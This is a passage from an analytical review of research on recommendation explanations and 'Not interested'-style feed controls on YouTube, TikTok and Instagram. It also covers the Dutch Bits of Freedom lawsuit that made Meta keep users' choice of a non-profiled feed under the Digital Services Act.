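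The percentages describe interface elements, not how often people see them while scrolling. Guo and Wei present them as snapshots that vary by region, device and account, and don't report how well independent coders would agree. More importantly, they didn't test whether any explanation was accurate. A link to a log makes it possible to check a reason but doesn't show that anyone has checked it, and a clearly worded false reason raises a platform's legibility score as much as an equally clear true one.

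### What people make of the explanations

*Understanding the “Why”* (Alam, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) compared how 120 people perceived the explanations on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. It used a vignette experiment, in which participants judge prepared scenarios instead of their own experience. They rated the explanations for understandability, actionability, clarity, trust, satisfaction and scepticism.

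People who knew more about algorithms gave better ratings, and this knowledge mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation. Participants were generally satisfied, yet many doubted that platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. Alam and colleagues call this paradoxical, but it seems reasonable, since an explanation can be clear and pleasant to read and still leave out most of what happened.

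They conclude that better interface design can't solve the problem alone and that users need more algorithmic literacy. The first conclusion may be right, but the experiment compared only styles that platforms already use, so it can't rule out that a very different design, such as one with links to evidence, would do better. The literacy finding is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that teaching people about algorithms would change their ratings, or that higher ratings would be good if the explanations were false. Using a vignette also removes the one advantage users have over outside experts, which is that they know their own activity. Someone who never comments might notice a false claim about their own comments, but wouldn't notice a false claim about a character in a scenario.

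### The tools today

It is unclear whether TikTok's tool still exists. It has reportedly disappeared since the audit, but TikTok doesn't appear to have announced its removal. Make Tech Easier's *You Can Now Add Your Favorite Videos to Your TikTok For You Page*, an undated guide to the app's topic settings, lists "Share" and then "Why This Video" as one way to reach them. When the guide was written, then, the explanation led to a control, so users could do more with it than with the version dot.LA had tried. However, topic settings can't change what is popular in a person's country.

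Other platforms explain individual recommendations too. Meta extended "Why am I seeing this?" to reels in 2023. *Exploring social media users’ experiences with algorithmic transparency cues* (Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues, 2025) lists Instagram and LinkedIn among the platforms that have started to show why they recommended certain posts. Alam and colleagues also treat Facebook and X as offering such explanations. The evidence for YouTube is weaker. Guo and Wei found cues about recommendations in all six apps, but their count includes settings and help pages, so it doesn't establish that YouTube gives a reason for each video.

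None of these studies compared the reasons with a known account history, so the evidence about accuracy comes almost entirely from one audit of TikTok. Researchers could repeat the audit's simplest test on any app that gives reasons based on past actions, by creating a new account that never comments and recording how often the app lists the account's comments as a reason.

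## Buttons that tell a feed what not to show

People who can't find out why a video appeared can still ask for fewer like it. Most large platforms have a "Not interested" button or a similar one. Researchers can test these buttons without knowing how the ranking works, by pressing one and counting how many similar videos appear afterwards. Two teams have run such controlled experiments on YouTube and one on TikTok.

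### What YouTube promises

YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* lists four ways to reject a video. A person can mark it "Not interested", choose "Don't recommend channel", dislike it, or remove it from their watch history. YouTube describes the effects cautiously, stating that feedback from the first two "may be used to tune your recommendations" and that dislikes can "influence" them.

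YouTube was more definite when it introduced "Don't recommend channel" in 2019. iClarified's *YouTube App Now Lets You Remove Video Suggestions From Channels* quotes the announcement: "you should no longer see videos from that channel suggested to you". Users might still see the channel's videos in some cases, such as when they subscribed to it or searched for its videos.

A computer can carry out an instruction to block a channel with a rule that drops every video from that channel before the feed loads. "Not interested" is harder to interpret. Someone who presses it on a clip from a war might be objecting to the clip, the presenter, the war or violent footage in general. YouTube asks a follow-up question, but it can't tell what to avoid next time from the two main answers it offers, which are that the person has already watched the video or doesn't like it. On some devices, the person can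 also choose to block the channel.

### Pressing against watching

Someone might watch 150 videos in an evening and press a button on one of them, so a model that learns from everything people do has far more behaviour than requests to learn from. One way to use the presses is to predict them, as platforms predict likes and shares, and subtract the prediction from the score:

score = P(watch to the end) − 5 × P(press "Not interested")

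Suppose a person has an 80% chance of watching a certain cooking video to the end and a 1% chance of pressing the button. The video scores 0.75. After the person presses the button on a similar video, the model raises the chance of another press to 5%, and the score falls to 0.55. If anything above 0.50 appears in the feed, the cooking video still appears. A few more presses might raise the chance to 10%, which would bring the score down to 0.30 and remove the video. (The numbers are invented.)

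The two kinds of signal conflict in practice. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examined KuaiRand, a public dataset from a Chinese video app, and found that people sometimes flagged a video as unwanted even though its watch time was high. In an interview study, *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), one participant had finished a single long video and then had to press "Not interested" on related posts several times to offset it. Other participants tried to control their feeds through their behaviour. Some watched a video repeatedly to get more like it, and some talked loudly about a subject so that the app would overhear. These tactics rest on users' theories about their feeds, which may be wrong.

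The best evidence of how far what people watch can mislead a platform about their interests comes from Meta. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Instagram's "Your Algorithm", the editable list of a person's inferred interests. When Meta asked 393 users to check 7,261 of these interests, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected content they had viewed without being interested in it, and 29% were interests they no longer had. Behaviour is therefore a good guide to what people like, but many of its errors are ones that only the person can correct.

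### Mozilla's placebo button

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested all four of YouTube's controls with volunteers in *Does this button work?*, published in September 2022. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video and recommendation. Mozilla randomly assigned what the button did. In each of four groups, it sent YouTube one type of feedback, which was a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the person's history. In a fifth group, the button was a placebo that sent nothing. A sixth group had the extension but saw no button.

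Because of the placebo, everyone in the comparison had tried to reject something, and only the message to YouTube differed.

Mozilla's measure is the bad-recommendation rate. It pairs each rejected video with every video that YouTube recommends to the same person afterwards, and counts a pair as bad if the two are too similar:

bad-recommendation rate = bad pairs / all pairs

Each pair consists of a rejected video and a later recommendation, so someone who rejects two videos and then gets 100 recommendations produces 200 pairs. Twenty-four research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs by hand, and Mozilla trained a model on their judgements to estimate the rest of its 163 million pairs. The model's estimate of the rate in the placebo group was about 2.3%.

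Of the four controls, "Don't recommend channel" prevented the most bad recommendations (43%), followed by removal from history (29%), dislike (12%) and "Not interested" (11%). Mozilla calculated these reductions from the pairs that people had judged. It had chosen most of those pairs to cover a wide range of predicted similarity, so the reductions may not apply exactly to an ordinary feed. If they do, a person who rejects a video would find about 23 similar ones among the next 1,000 recommendations with the placebo, 13 after "Don't recommend channel" and 20 after "Not interested", which would be hard to tell apart from the placebo.

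Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* breaks the results down further:

- **By channel.** With the placebo, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the rejected video's channel. "Don't recommend channel" cut this to about 0.1%. Some participants may have searched for the channel again, which YouTube's announcement allowed for, but Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.
- **By page.** The controls worked slightly better on the homepage than in the sidebar next to a video.
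- **By time.** The controls were about as effective after four weeks as in the first week.

Overall, the rate of bad recommendations fell over time, probably because people's interests and the popular videos changed. Mozilla's website gives a different impression. It shows the timeline of a user who removed a medical video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough, and who kept getting videos from the same series for three months, apparently without a break. Another contrast with the overall trend is one participant's complaint that "eventually it always comes back".

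### How much the Mozilla figures can support

Only 6,147 of the study's 22,722 participants rejected a video, according to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, though the study is usually described by the larger number. It is still a large experiment, with roughly 1,200 people for each version of the button and about five rejected videos per person. Heavy YouTube users contributed more pairs, but Mozilla found no meaningful differences when it also calculated the results per rejected video and per participant.

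Tubefilter (2022) raised two other objections, that the volunteers chose to install the extension and that Mozilla's Firefox competes with Google's Chrome. Self-selection limits how far the numbers apply to other people, but it doesn't bias the comparison between randomly assigned groups. The competition with Google is a reason to read Mozilla's wording with care, and "ineffective" is a strong word for a button that prevents 43% of unwanted videos.

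What participants did after pressing matters more. People in the placebo group could still use YouTube's own buttons, which would make the controls look weaker than they are. People in every group could also keep watching videos like the ones they had rejected, which would probably have the same effect. The figures therefore estimate what pressing a button achieves in ordinary use, rather than the most it could achieve.

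Whether two videos are similar is also debatable. One of Mozilla's examples of a bad recommendation pairs two Fox News clips of the presenter Tucker Carlson, one about Justin Trudeau and one about transgender people. A viewer tired of Carlson would agree that the second was unwanted, but one tired of Canadian politics might not.

YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez responded that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. She added that Mozilla hadn't taken into account how YouTube's systems work, a statement that 9to5Google also carried.

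If that is what the buttons are for, a low score on Mozilla's measure doesn't show that YouTube broke a promise. The echo-chamber argument is reasonable for political opinions, but it's hard to see what a person loses by never seeing another horror film trailer. YouTube also invites people to press "Not interested" to make recommendations more relevant, and many will assume that this applies to more than one video. Mozilla suggested naming each button after its outcome, such as "Block future recommendations on this topic", instead of the feeling it expresses. YouTube couldn't honestly use that label, which is a good reason to find one that accurately describes what the button does.

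The extension also gave some evidence that people use controls more when they are easier to reach. Participants who saw Mozilla's button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's menus. People varied so much that this difference wasn't statistically significant. It became significant when Mozilla left out everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, but the button itself affects who passes that limit, so leaving those people out could bias the comparison.

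### Forty presses by a sock puppet

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested the same controls with sock-puppet accounts, which watch only the videos specified in their scripts. They chose four subjects a person might want to avoid: the alt-right (a white nationalist movement), antitheism (active criticism of religion by atheists), the political left and the political right. They represented each subject with a list of YouTube channels.

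In August 2022, each account watched 40 videos on its subject, each for up to 30 minutes. It then spent 40 rounds trying to remove the subject from its recommendations using one method. An account using "Not interested" loaded the homepage, pressed the button on the first video from a listed channel, and refreshed. If there was no such video, it only refreshed. Five accounts used each method for each subject, and 139 of the 140 ran successfully. The team recorded the top ten recommendations before the viewing, after it, and after the 40 rounds.

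The viewing raised the subjects' share of the homepage from between 2% and 11% to between 20% and 37%. The shares before and after the clean-up were:

| Method | Alt-right | Antitheism | Political left | Political right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshing only | 20% → 22% | 32% → 38% | 20% → 34% | 32% → 42% |
| "Not interested" | 18% → 0% | 42% → 2% | 28% → 10% | 26% → 2% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 28% → 10% | 44% → 22% | 30% → 16% | 36% → 24% |
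| Deleting watched videos | 20% → 0% | 32% → 24% | 30% → 0% | 24% → 4% |

"Not interested" worked best, reducing the subject's share of the homepage by an average of 88%. For three of the four subjects, the share ended up lower than before the account had watched anything. The button also removed videos from channels on which the account had never pressed it, so YouTube must have generalised from the presses. "Don't recommend channel" removed almost everything from the blocked channels, but other channels on the same subject still filled 16% to 24% of the homepage.

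None of the methods had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a video. After 40 rounds of "Not interested", the unwanted subjects made up an average of 31% of these recommendations, compared with 30% before. But the team always measured this beside the same video, which was about the unwanted subject. Someone who rejects alt-right videos 40 times and then opens one has given YouTube a new reason to suggest more. The result shows that the button can't outweigh the video that is playing, but the team didn't test its effect beside a video about something else.

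With only five accounts per combination, the study could easily miss moderate effects. The exact form of its statistical test can't give a p-value below about 0.03, even if all five accounts improve. The average share beside the video fell from 28.5% to 21.5% after watched videos were deleted, which may be a real effect that the test was too weak to confirm.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults, of whom 274 passed the attention checks, and weighted the answers to match the country's YouTube users. About 94% knew of the dislike button, but 44% had never heard of "Not interested". Among people who knew of "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to try to stop them. Only 38% had used dislike for this purpose. Many people who might have used "Not interested", the better control, didn't know it existed.

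### Why one test found 11% and the other 88%

| Control | Similar videos prevented (Mozilla) | Average cut in homepage share (Liu and colleagues) | Users who knew of it | Users' rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% | 56% | 3.4 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% | 35% | 4.1 |
| Removal from history | 29% | 77% | 51% | 3.8 |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% or 45% | 94% | 2.5 |

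(The sock puppets disliked either newly recommended videos, for a cut of 30%, or videos they had already watched, for 45%.)

The two studies collected their data within a few months of each other, so a change at YouTube is possible but not the most likely reason for the gap. The number of presses probably matters more. Suppose that each press of "Not interested" removes a fixed fraction of the unwanted videos that remain. If 40 presses leave 12% of them, each press removes

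1 − 0.12^(1/40) ≈ 5%.

The sock puppets pressed fewer than 40 times, because they eventually ran out of videos to reject. If they pressed 20 times and each press removed the same fraction, that fraction was about 10%, close to Mozilla's 11%. Mozilla's participants rejected about five videos each over as much as half a year, and many of those were probably on different subjects, so they may often have pressed the button only once per subject. The fixed fraction is only an assumption, but it shows that both results could be true of the same button.

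The accounts also differed. A sock puppet's whole viewing history was 40 videos, and it stopped watching videos on the subject once it began pressing the buttons. Mozilla's volunteers often had years of history and kept watching whatever they liked.

The page where the recommendations appeared explains less of the difference between the two results. Mozilla counted both homepage and sidebar recommendations, and Liu and colleagues found no significant effect in the sidebar. If "Not interested" prevented 88% of unwanted videos on the homepage and none in the sidebar, an average of 11% would mean that only one in eight recommendations came from the homepage. Mozilla would also have found a large gap between the two pages, but it found a small one.

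The studies used different measures too. Liu and colleagues counted any video from a channel on their list, after the subject had reached an average of 28% of the feed. Mozilla looked for videos that resembled one particular video, and these were rare to begin with. A button that acts on broad subjects would do better on Liu and colleagues' measure.

None of this explains why the two studies ranked the controls differently. "Don't recommend channel" was the most effective control for Mozilla's volunteers, but for the sock puppets it came well behind "Not interested". A tendency for the volunteers' unwanted videos to come from a single channel does not seem to explain the difference, because "Don't recommend channel" was still the best control when Mozilla counted only videos from other channels. The people in the survey rated the four controls in almost the same order as Mozilla's results,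 with "Don't recommend channel" first and removal from history second. This is modest evidence that Mozilla's order is closer to what users experience.

### Two futures for the same TikTok account

Bots and volunteers each lack something the other provides. Kaplan and colleagues at Northeastern University looked for a way to give several accounts identical histories and then make them behave differently, an approach they called cloning.

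TikTok's app reports to the company which videos an account watches or skips. To clone an account, the researchers recorded these messages, rewrote them to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them to TikTok without playing the videos again. TikTok rejects messages that lack a valid signature, so the researchers signed theirs with the app's own signing function, running on a simulated Android phone. To check that cloning worked, they requested the next 200 videos for an account that had been watching cooking, four clones of it and three fresh accounts, without reporting any of the videos as watched or skipped. The clones' share of cooking videos was statistically indistinguishable from the original's and well above that of the fresh accounts.

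The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. The team ran it five times per topic with new accounts, which makes fifteen runs, and each run had three phases of 200 videos:

1. **Building an interest.** One account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through its feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest after two seconds at most. Another account skipped everything.
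2. **Rejecting the topic.** Clones of the first account either skipped videos on the topic or watched them and then pressed "Not interested".
3. **Changing course.** Half of these clones carried on as before. The other half went back to watching the topic.

In the first phase, TikTok's feed adapted quickly to the interests. Cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5% of the feed, and fitness reached 38%. For accounts that skipped everything, the shares were 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% for the other two.

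Before the fifteen runs, the team tried the second phase on cooking alone, with two clones for each behaviour. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the clones that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from the figure for accounts with no interest in cooking.

The researchers compared these shares with a two-proportion z-test, treating each pair of accounts as one sample of 400 videos. For watching against skipping, that means 122 cooking videos against 64:

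pooled share = (122 + 64) / 800 = 0.2325

standard error = √(0.2325 × 0.7675 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.030

z = (0.305 − 0.160) / 0.030 ≈ 4.9

The z of 4.9 exceeds 2.58, the threshold for significance at the 99% level that the team used, but the formula assumes 800 independent videos, and these came from four accounts with 200 videos each. The design effect is therefore 1 + 199ρ, where ρ is the correlation between videos in the same feed, and a ρ of only 0.013 would bring z below 2.58. The comparison between watching and pressing "Not interested" is more robust, because its z is about 9.6 and ρ would have to reach about 0.065 to bring it below 2.58.

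The fifteen runs together are better evidence than the z-score from any one run, because each run used new accounts. In ten runs, "Not interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did, and in the other five the two worked about equally well. Clustering could produce false differences within a run, but these would be as likely to favour skipping as pressing the button. If all ten differences were false, the chance that they would all point the same way is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

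This also directly tests an explicit signal against an implicit one. The accounts that pressed "Not interested" had first watched the video, which TikTok normally treats as a sign of interest, but they still ended up with fewer videos on the topic than accounts that skipped such videos. So on TikTok, pressing the button can outweigh watching the same video, at least when an account presses it every time. Few people would be that persistent, especially since TikTok puts the button in the share menu or behind a long press.

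One weakness is that a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, used text such as captions and hashtags to judge whether a video was on topic. It was right about 94% to 96% of the time but missed about a fifth of the cooking videos. Accounts that were supposed to watch or reject those videos skipped them instead, which probably reduced the differences between the accounts.

### Did TikTok forget?

Kaplan and colleagues report that once accounts stop signalling disinterest, many see the topic take over their feeds again. They call this a relapse, and count one whenever the account that changed course saw significantly more of the topic than the one that carried on rejecting it:

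| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The accounts that relapsed had stopped pressing the button and had also gone back to watching every video on the topic that TikTok showed them, while the comparison accounts were still rejecting such videos. Any recommender that responds to behaviour would treat the two groups differently, even if it still took every earlier press into account, so the relapse doesn't show that TikTok discards what people tell it.

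To test whether "Not interested" presses lose their effect, researchers would need another clone that watches the topic in the third phase but had never rejected it. If this clone and the account that had pressed the button saw the topic equally often, the earlier presses would no longer be affecting the feed. If the account that had pressed the button still saw less of the topic, TikTok would be giving weight to both the presses and the new behaviour.

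The ten runs without a relapse after "Not interested" are just as ambiguous. TikTok may have kept applying the preference. But by the end of the second phase the button had often removed most of the topic, so the account had few videos on it to watch and little chance to show renewed interest. The team stopped the second phase at 200 videos partly to leave some videos on the topic for the third. It also used only one account for each behaviour in the third phase, so it could have missed smaller relapses.

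For some people, a relapse in this narrower sense is still the outcome that matters. Someone who is trying to stop gambling may press "Not interested" on betting videos for a week and then watch a few on a bad evening. The experiment can't settle whether TikTok should treat those views as a change of mind or a lapse, because that depends on what the button is for. It does show that rejecting 200 videos didn't reliably protect an account that started watching again.

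Kaplan and colleagues caution that their results may not fully apply to real users, who like, share and follow, and who may replace an old interest with a new one. They also point out that users may complain that the button does nothing even when there is a statistically significant drop, because the drop may still be smaller than they expect.

### Sliders, filters and typed requests

Some newer controls let people name a subject instead of rejecting videos one by one. TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) introduced "Manage Topics", which adjusts how often the feed includes each of more than ten broad subjects, such as travel or sports. TikTok later began testing a similar setting for AI-generated videos, according to ETCentric's *TikTok Testing User-Controlled Feed Filter for GenAI Content*. TikTok warns that the topic settings "won't eliminate any topics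 entirely", so seeing football after turning sports down to the minimum would not contradict the company's description.

TikTok makes a firmer promise about its keyword filters, which it says "will restrict content containing any keyword" that a user adds. An AI version also covers synonyms and shows the user which words it has added. A researcher could test the promise in an afternoon by filtering a common word and searching for it in the captions of the next few hundred videos.

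Resets are the most drastic of these tools. TikTok promises that a refreshed feed will resemble a new account's, which could be checked using figures from the first phase of the cloning study. The feed of an account that has been watching cooking videos should fall from around 44% cooking videos to near 9%, a difference that even a small test would detect. On YouTube, people can start again by deleting their watch history. The sock puppets that deleted their 40 videos one at a time came close to doing this. The deletions cleared alt-right and political left videos from their homepages but removed only a quarter of the antitheist videos.

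Other controls let people type what they want. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) argues for this approach. People often engage out of habit with posts they would not choose on reflection, and a feed that learns from engagement will show them more of these posts. A typed instruction instead records a conscious preference. The paper proposes that platforms keep a log of a person's instructions, with buttons to strengthen or weaken each one if the feed under- or overreacts.

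YouTube's custom feed, an experiment for users in the United States, is more limited. A person types a request, such as guided meditations under ten minutes, and gets a separate feed next to the normal homepage. YouTube deletes the request after 30 days without use. Social Media Today reports that the company now allows up to eight of these feeds per person. A custom feed doesn't remove anything from the main one, so it helps people avoid a subject only while they are using it. Videos watched there do enter a person's history and may influence the homepage.

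Instagram's "Your Algorithm" changes the main feed, and Instagram now labels posts it recommends because of a listed interest, with text such as "From Running". Outside researchers could count these labelled posts before and after a change, but no independent test of "Your Algorithm", TikTok's topic settings or YouTube's custom feeds seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Meta's experiments on "Your Algorithm"

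The evidence so far comes from Meta, whose staff can run randomised experiments on real users and inspect the ranking system. In Guo and colleagues' system, a language model proposes interests based on a person's recent activity, and the system discards those supported by too few past actions. It stores the person's own additions and removals separately so that later guesses can't overwrite them. In theory, this fixes the fault that Panoptykon found in Facebook's ad settings, where the company deleted an interest at a user's request and then inferred a similar one.

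Meta has measured additions more thoroughly than removals. On the day people added new interests, they received a matching video for an average of 79.6% of them. This figure covers only people who then watched more than ten videos, and it overstates the effect of the request because some matching videos would have appeared anyway. In a separate experiment, Meta switched off the parts of the system that act on additions, and the share of new interests with a matching video fell by 33.5 percentage points. The two measures differ slightly, but together they suggest that nearly half of new interests would have had a matching video without those parts of the system.

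Meta compared two versions of the control for removing an interest. The existing version filters out videos that belong to the unwanted interest, and the new one also demotes videos that resemble it. With the new version, the share of removed interests that reappeared in people's recommendations was 11.8% lower on the same day and 24.0% lower after 28 days.

Those are relative reductions, and the paper doesn't give the rates behind them. If half of removed interests used to reappear the same day, about 44% still do, but if one in twenty did, the control was already working well. Meta also didn't include a group whose requests it ignored, like Mozilla's placebo group, so the experiment can't show how much asking for less of something helps.

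Meta's data also show why a platform might hesitate to follow explicit requests too closely. Among people who had added interests, recommendations that matched those interests had a like rate of 11.55%, compared with 9.90% for other recommendations. But people skipped the matching videos within three seconds slightly more often, and spent 10% less time on them. The comparison isn't randomised, and the two sets of videos may differ in other ways. If the pattern is real, though, a ranking designed to maximise viewing time will tend to favour other videos over the ones people asked for.

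## The option of a feed without profiling

Buttons such as "Not interested" change what a platform's models predict about a person. In the EU, people can also choose recommendations made without profiling, because Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer this option for each recommender system. The platform decides what replaces the profile. Platforms usually show posts from followed accounts in chronological order, but alphabetical order would also qualify. The profiled feed can remain the default.

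Article 27(3) requires platforms with several ways of ordering a feed to let people select and change their preferred one at any time, directly and easily, from the part of the interface where the ordering happens. Neither article explicitly requires the platform to remember the choice. The outcome of a Dutch lawsuit against Meta depended largely on whether the articles imply this requirement.

### Where Meta put the option

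In 2021 Facebook named a way to turn off personalisation of the feed "altogether" among its tools. By the summer of 2025, people had to search for the chronological feed on Facebook and on some versions of Instagram, and the choice didn't last. The layout is described in Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), an extract from the Dutch digital rights group's summons against Meta. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* summarises what the court made of each screen:

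| Screen | Where the option was | Easy enough to reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home, iPhone and web | Behind the "For You" label | Yes |
| Instagram home, Android | Behind the Instagram logo | No |
| Instagram Reels | Hidden, or visible only after swiping | No |
| Instagram comments | In the comments section | Yes |
| Facebook home | In a separate menu | No |
| Facebook comments | In the comments section | Yes |
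| Facebook Reels | Nowhere | No |

People who chose the chronological feed had to return to the profiled feed to open their messages or activity overview. Closing and reopening the app or website also restored the profiled feed. In the comments, the choice lasted for only one post, and profiled order returned on the next.

### From a complaint in Ireland to a court in Amsterdam

In April 2025 Bits of Freedom and three other organisations complained about Meta to the Irish regulator, which supervises the company because its European headquarters are in Dublin. Then the Dutch government fell, and an election was set for 29 October. Rejo Zenger of Bits of Freedom explains in Jahangir (2025), *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement*, that the group didn't want to wait for the regulator's decision, which could take many months. A Dutch court could act within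 weeks, though only for the Netherlands.

The group sent Meta formal demands on 1 August, and the two sides' lawyers met on 20 August without reaching an agreement. Bits of Freedom issued its summons on 8 September. It asked for six orders:

- Meta should stop undoing people's choice of feed.
- It should remember the choice when people close the app or move around in it.
- It should make the option easy to reach, with a clear written label.
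- It should mark profiled screens with the word "Profiled".
- It should publish how much each ranking factor matters, and why.
- It should show a pop-up explaining the default and how to change it.

For each day of non-compliance the group wanted €250,000, up to €100 million.

These were summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases. Baneke, Mandrescu and Wolters (2025) point out in *The Bits of Freedom Ruling* that the judge in such a case assesses which side is likely to win without investigating all the facts, so full proceedings could end differently.

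The Amsterdam District Court heard the case on 22 September and ruled on 2 October. It ordered Meta's Irish company to remember users' choice of feed across sections and sessions, and to make the option directly and easily accessible on the four screens where it was not. Meta had two weeks to comply or face a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The orders covered only users in the Netherlands, as Golunova (2025) notes in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*.

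The court refused to order the "Profiled" labels, the pop-up or the extra information about ranking factors. Dutch users can insist on a different feed but still can't find out how Meta weighs the factors in the usual one. The court also dismissed the claims against Meta's American parent company and its Dutch sales company, because the Irish company provides the service in Europe.

### Why a reset counts as a dark pattern

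The court found that the resets broke Article 25, the ban on manipulative interfaces, as well as Article 27(3). DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025), by a law firm, and Fabbri, in *Ineffective by design*, set out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who selects the non-profiled feed has to do something to get it, so they have probably thought about it.
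2. Opening another part of the app is not a decision to go back to profiling.
3. Meta therefore reverses a considered choice without any action by the user.
4. To keep the feed they want, people have to choose it again every time they use the app normally, which plausibly leads to "choice fatigue".
5. That is a significant interference with their autonomy.

The DSA's recitals define dark patterns as practices that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect", so the argument doesn't depend on what Meta intended.

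Only the fourth step makes a prediction about behaviour, and the court accepted that prediction as plausible without measuring the behaviour. The prediction is hard to doubt in this case, because someone who opens Instagram ten times a day would have to make the same choice ten times a day, and anyone who gives up gets the feed Meta prefers. A researcher could still test it by randomly assigning volunteers a setting that lasts or one that resets, and counting how many in each group still use the chronological feed a month later.

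Bits of Freedom had argued that the missing message button also steered people back to profiling, but it hadn't asked for an order on that point, and the court left the complaint undecided. Meta could therefore comply with both orders and still offer a chronological feed with fewer functions.

### Meta's side

Meta said that it had already made major changes to its systems for the DSA and had told Dutch users how to browse without personalisation. In a response to draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, Meta argues that the law only requires a non-profiled option to exist and be accessible, and does not specify when a platform must present it. It adds that people are used to switching between algorithmic, chronological and close-friends feeds as they like.

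On that view, a chronological feed is like a tab that people visit, and few people expect an app to reopen on the last tab they used. The wording of Article 27(3) partly supports this, since it mentions selecting and changing an option but not saving it. But the article also calls it the person's *preferred* option, and if the app resets the choice whenever it closes, the person has only selected a feed for that session. The court's reading is more natural, although the text doesn't require it.

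Meta also objected to a national court deciding the matter at all. A spokesperson told reporters that such cases "threaten the digital single market", according to PYMNTS. The worry has some substance, because Facebook and Instagram run across the whole EU under one law. If courts in 27 countries each specify where a button goes, Meta may have to build several versions of the same screen. Brandstätter (2026), in *Big Tech is seeing lawsuits stack up over EU digital rules*, also sees a risk of inconsistent obligations.

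Dutch ministers answered a similar point in parliament, in *Vragen van het lid Kathmann (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Kathmann, Karremans and Van Marum, 2025). They wrote that the judge had interpreted existing EU rules, not created a stricter Dutch one, that the DSA allows civil lawsuits alongside supervision by regulators, and that the EU's Court of Justice gives the final interpretation of the law. Meta could also have avoided a patchwork here by making the same change everywhere, though that would not help if a second court ordered something incompatible.

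### How long the change took

Meta told the District Court that the orders would require radical changes taking six to twelve months. It also argued that any order should lapse after the election, which was little more than five weeks after the hearing. Fabbri calls these arguments seemingly inconsistent and takes them as a sign that Meta didn't intend to comply. They are weak evidence of intent, because lawyers often argue in the alternative. But if the court had accepted both arguments, no Dutch user would have seen a change.

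Bits of Freedom thought two weeks was enough. In its summons, it pointed out that X, Bluesky, LinkedIn and Strava already had lasting settings, and that Instagram's own website offered direct access to non-profiled options. These examples showed that the feature was possible, but not how quickly Meta could add it to apps already in use.

Meta appealed and asked for the orders to be suspended until 31 January 2026. It told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) that the changes affected the core of both platforms, had to meet privacy and security rules and pass internal tests, and needed approval from Apple and Google. On 28 October, the day before the election that had made the case urgent, the court suspended the orders until 31 December, and the election took place under the old design. The court accepted that a quicker temporary fix would save little time and carry much greater risks, but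 it held Meta to a period the company itself had mentioned, three months from the first ruling.

Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the first ruling. Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026) dates them to 1 January and reports that Dutch users could now make a lasting switch to a chronological feed of posts only from accounts they follow. At the time, the group thought Meta had made most, but not all, of the required changes.

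About 4% of users would not see them until mid-March because of bugs and other technical problems. If the share was the same on both platforms, that would be roughly 400,000 of Facebook's 9.9 million Dutch users and 330,000 of Instagram's 8.2 million. So six months was an overestimate for most users, and two weeks was probably never realistic.

### The appeal ruling of March 2026

According to Bits of Freedom, Meta withdrew its objections to the substance of the ruling one working day before the appeal hearing on 26 January. In its judgment of 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) records that Meta dropped grounds four to seven and no longer contested, in this appeal, the finding that it had broken the DSA. Meta said it still disagreed with the finding and would fight it in full proceedings. The remaining dispute was mostly about urgency, the deadline and the penalty.

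The court held that the case was still urgent after the election because the claims were meant to stop an ongoing violation and protect people's freedom to gather information. It found that the 4% was a small share but still a significant number of people.

The court also raised the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old maximum after 50 days, and the court thought this gave the company too little reason to comply. If every day on which some users lacked the change counts as a breach, the penalties from 1 January to mid-March would come to about €7.4 million, but the court did not decide whether Meta owed anything.

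On another point, the court ruled against Bits of Freedom, which had argued that the small "v" beside "For You" on Instagram doesn't make it clear enough that another feed exists. The court reasoned that the symbol is a common sign for a drop-down menu, so users can plausibly understand it. The judgment cites no test with users. Users may also recognise the menu without knowing that it contains a feed without profiling, and a usability study could measure how many people know that.

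EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026), a joint statement by the organisations behind the Irish complaint, says the appeal court confirmed Meta's "continuing unlawful conduct". This overstates the judgment, which in English translation refers to "(alleged) ongoing unlawful conduct" when explaining why the claims were urgent. The District Court's finding stands because Meta stopped contesting it, and the appeal judges did not examine it.

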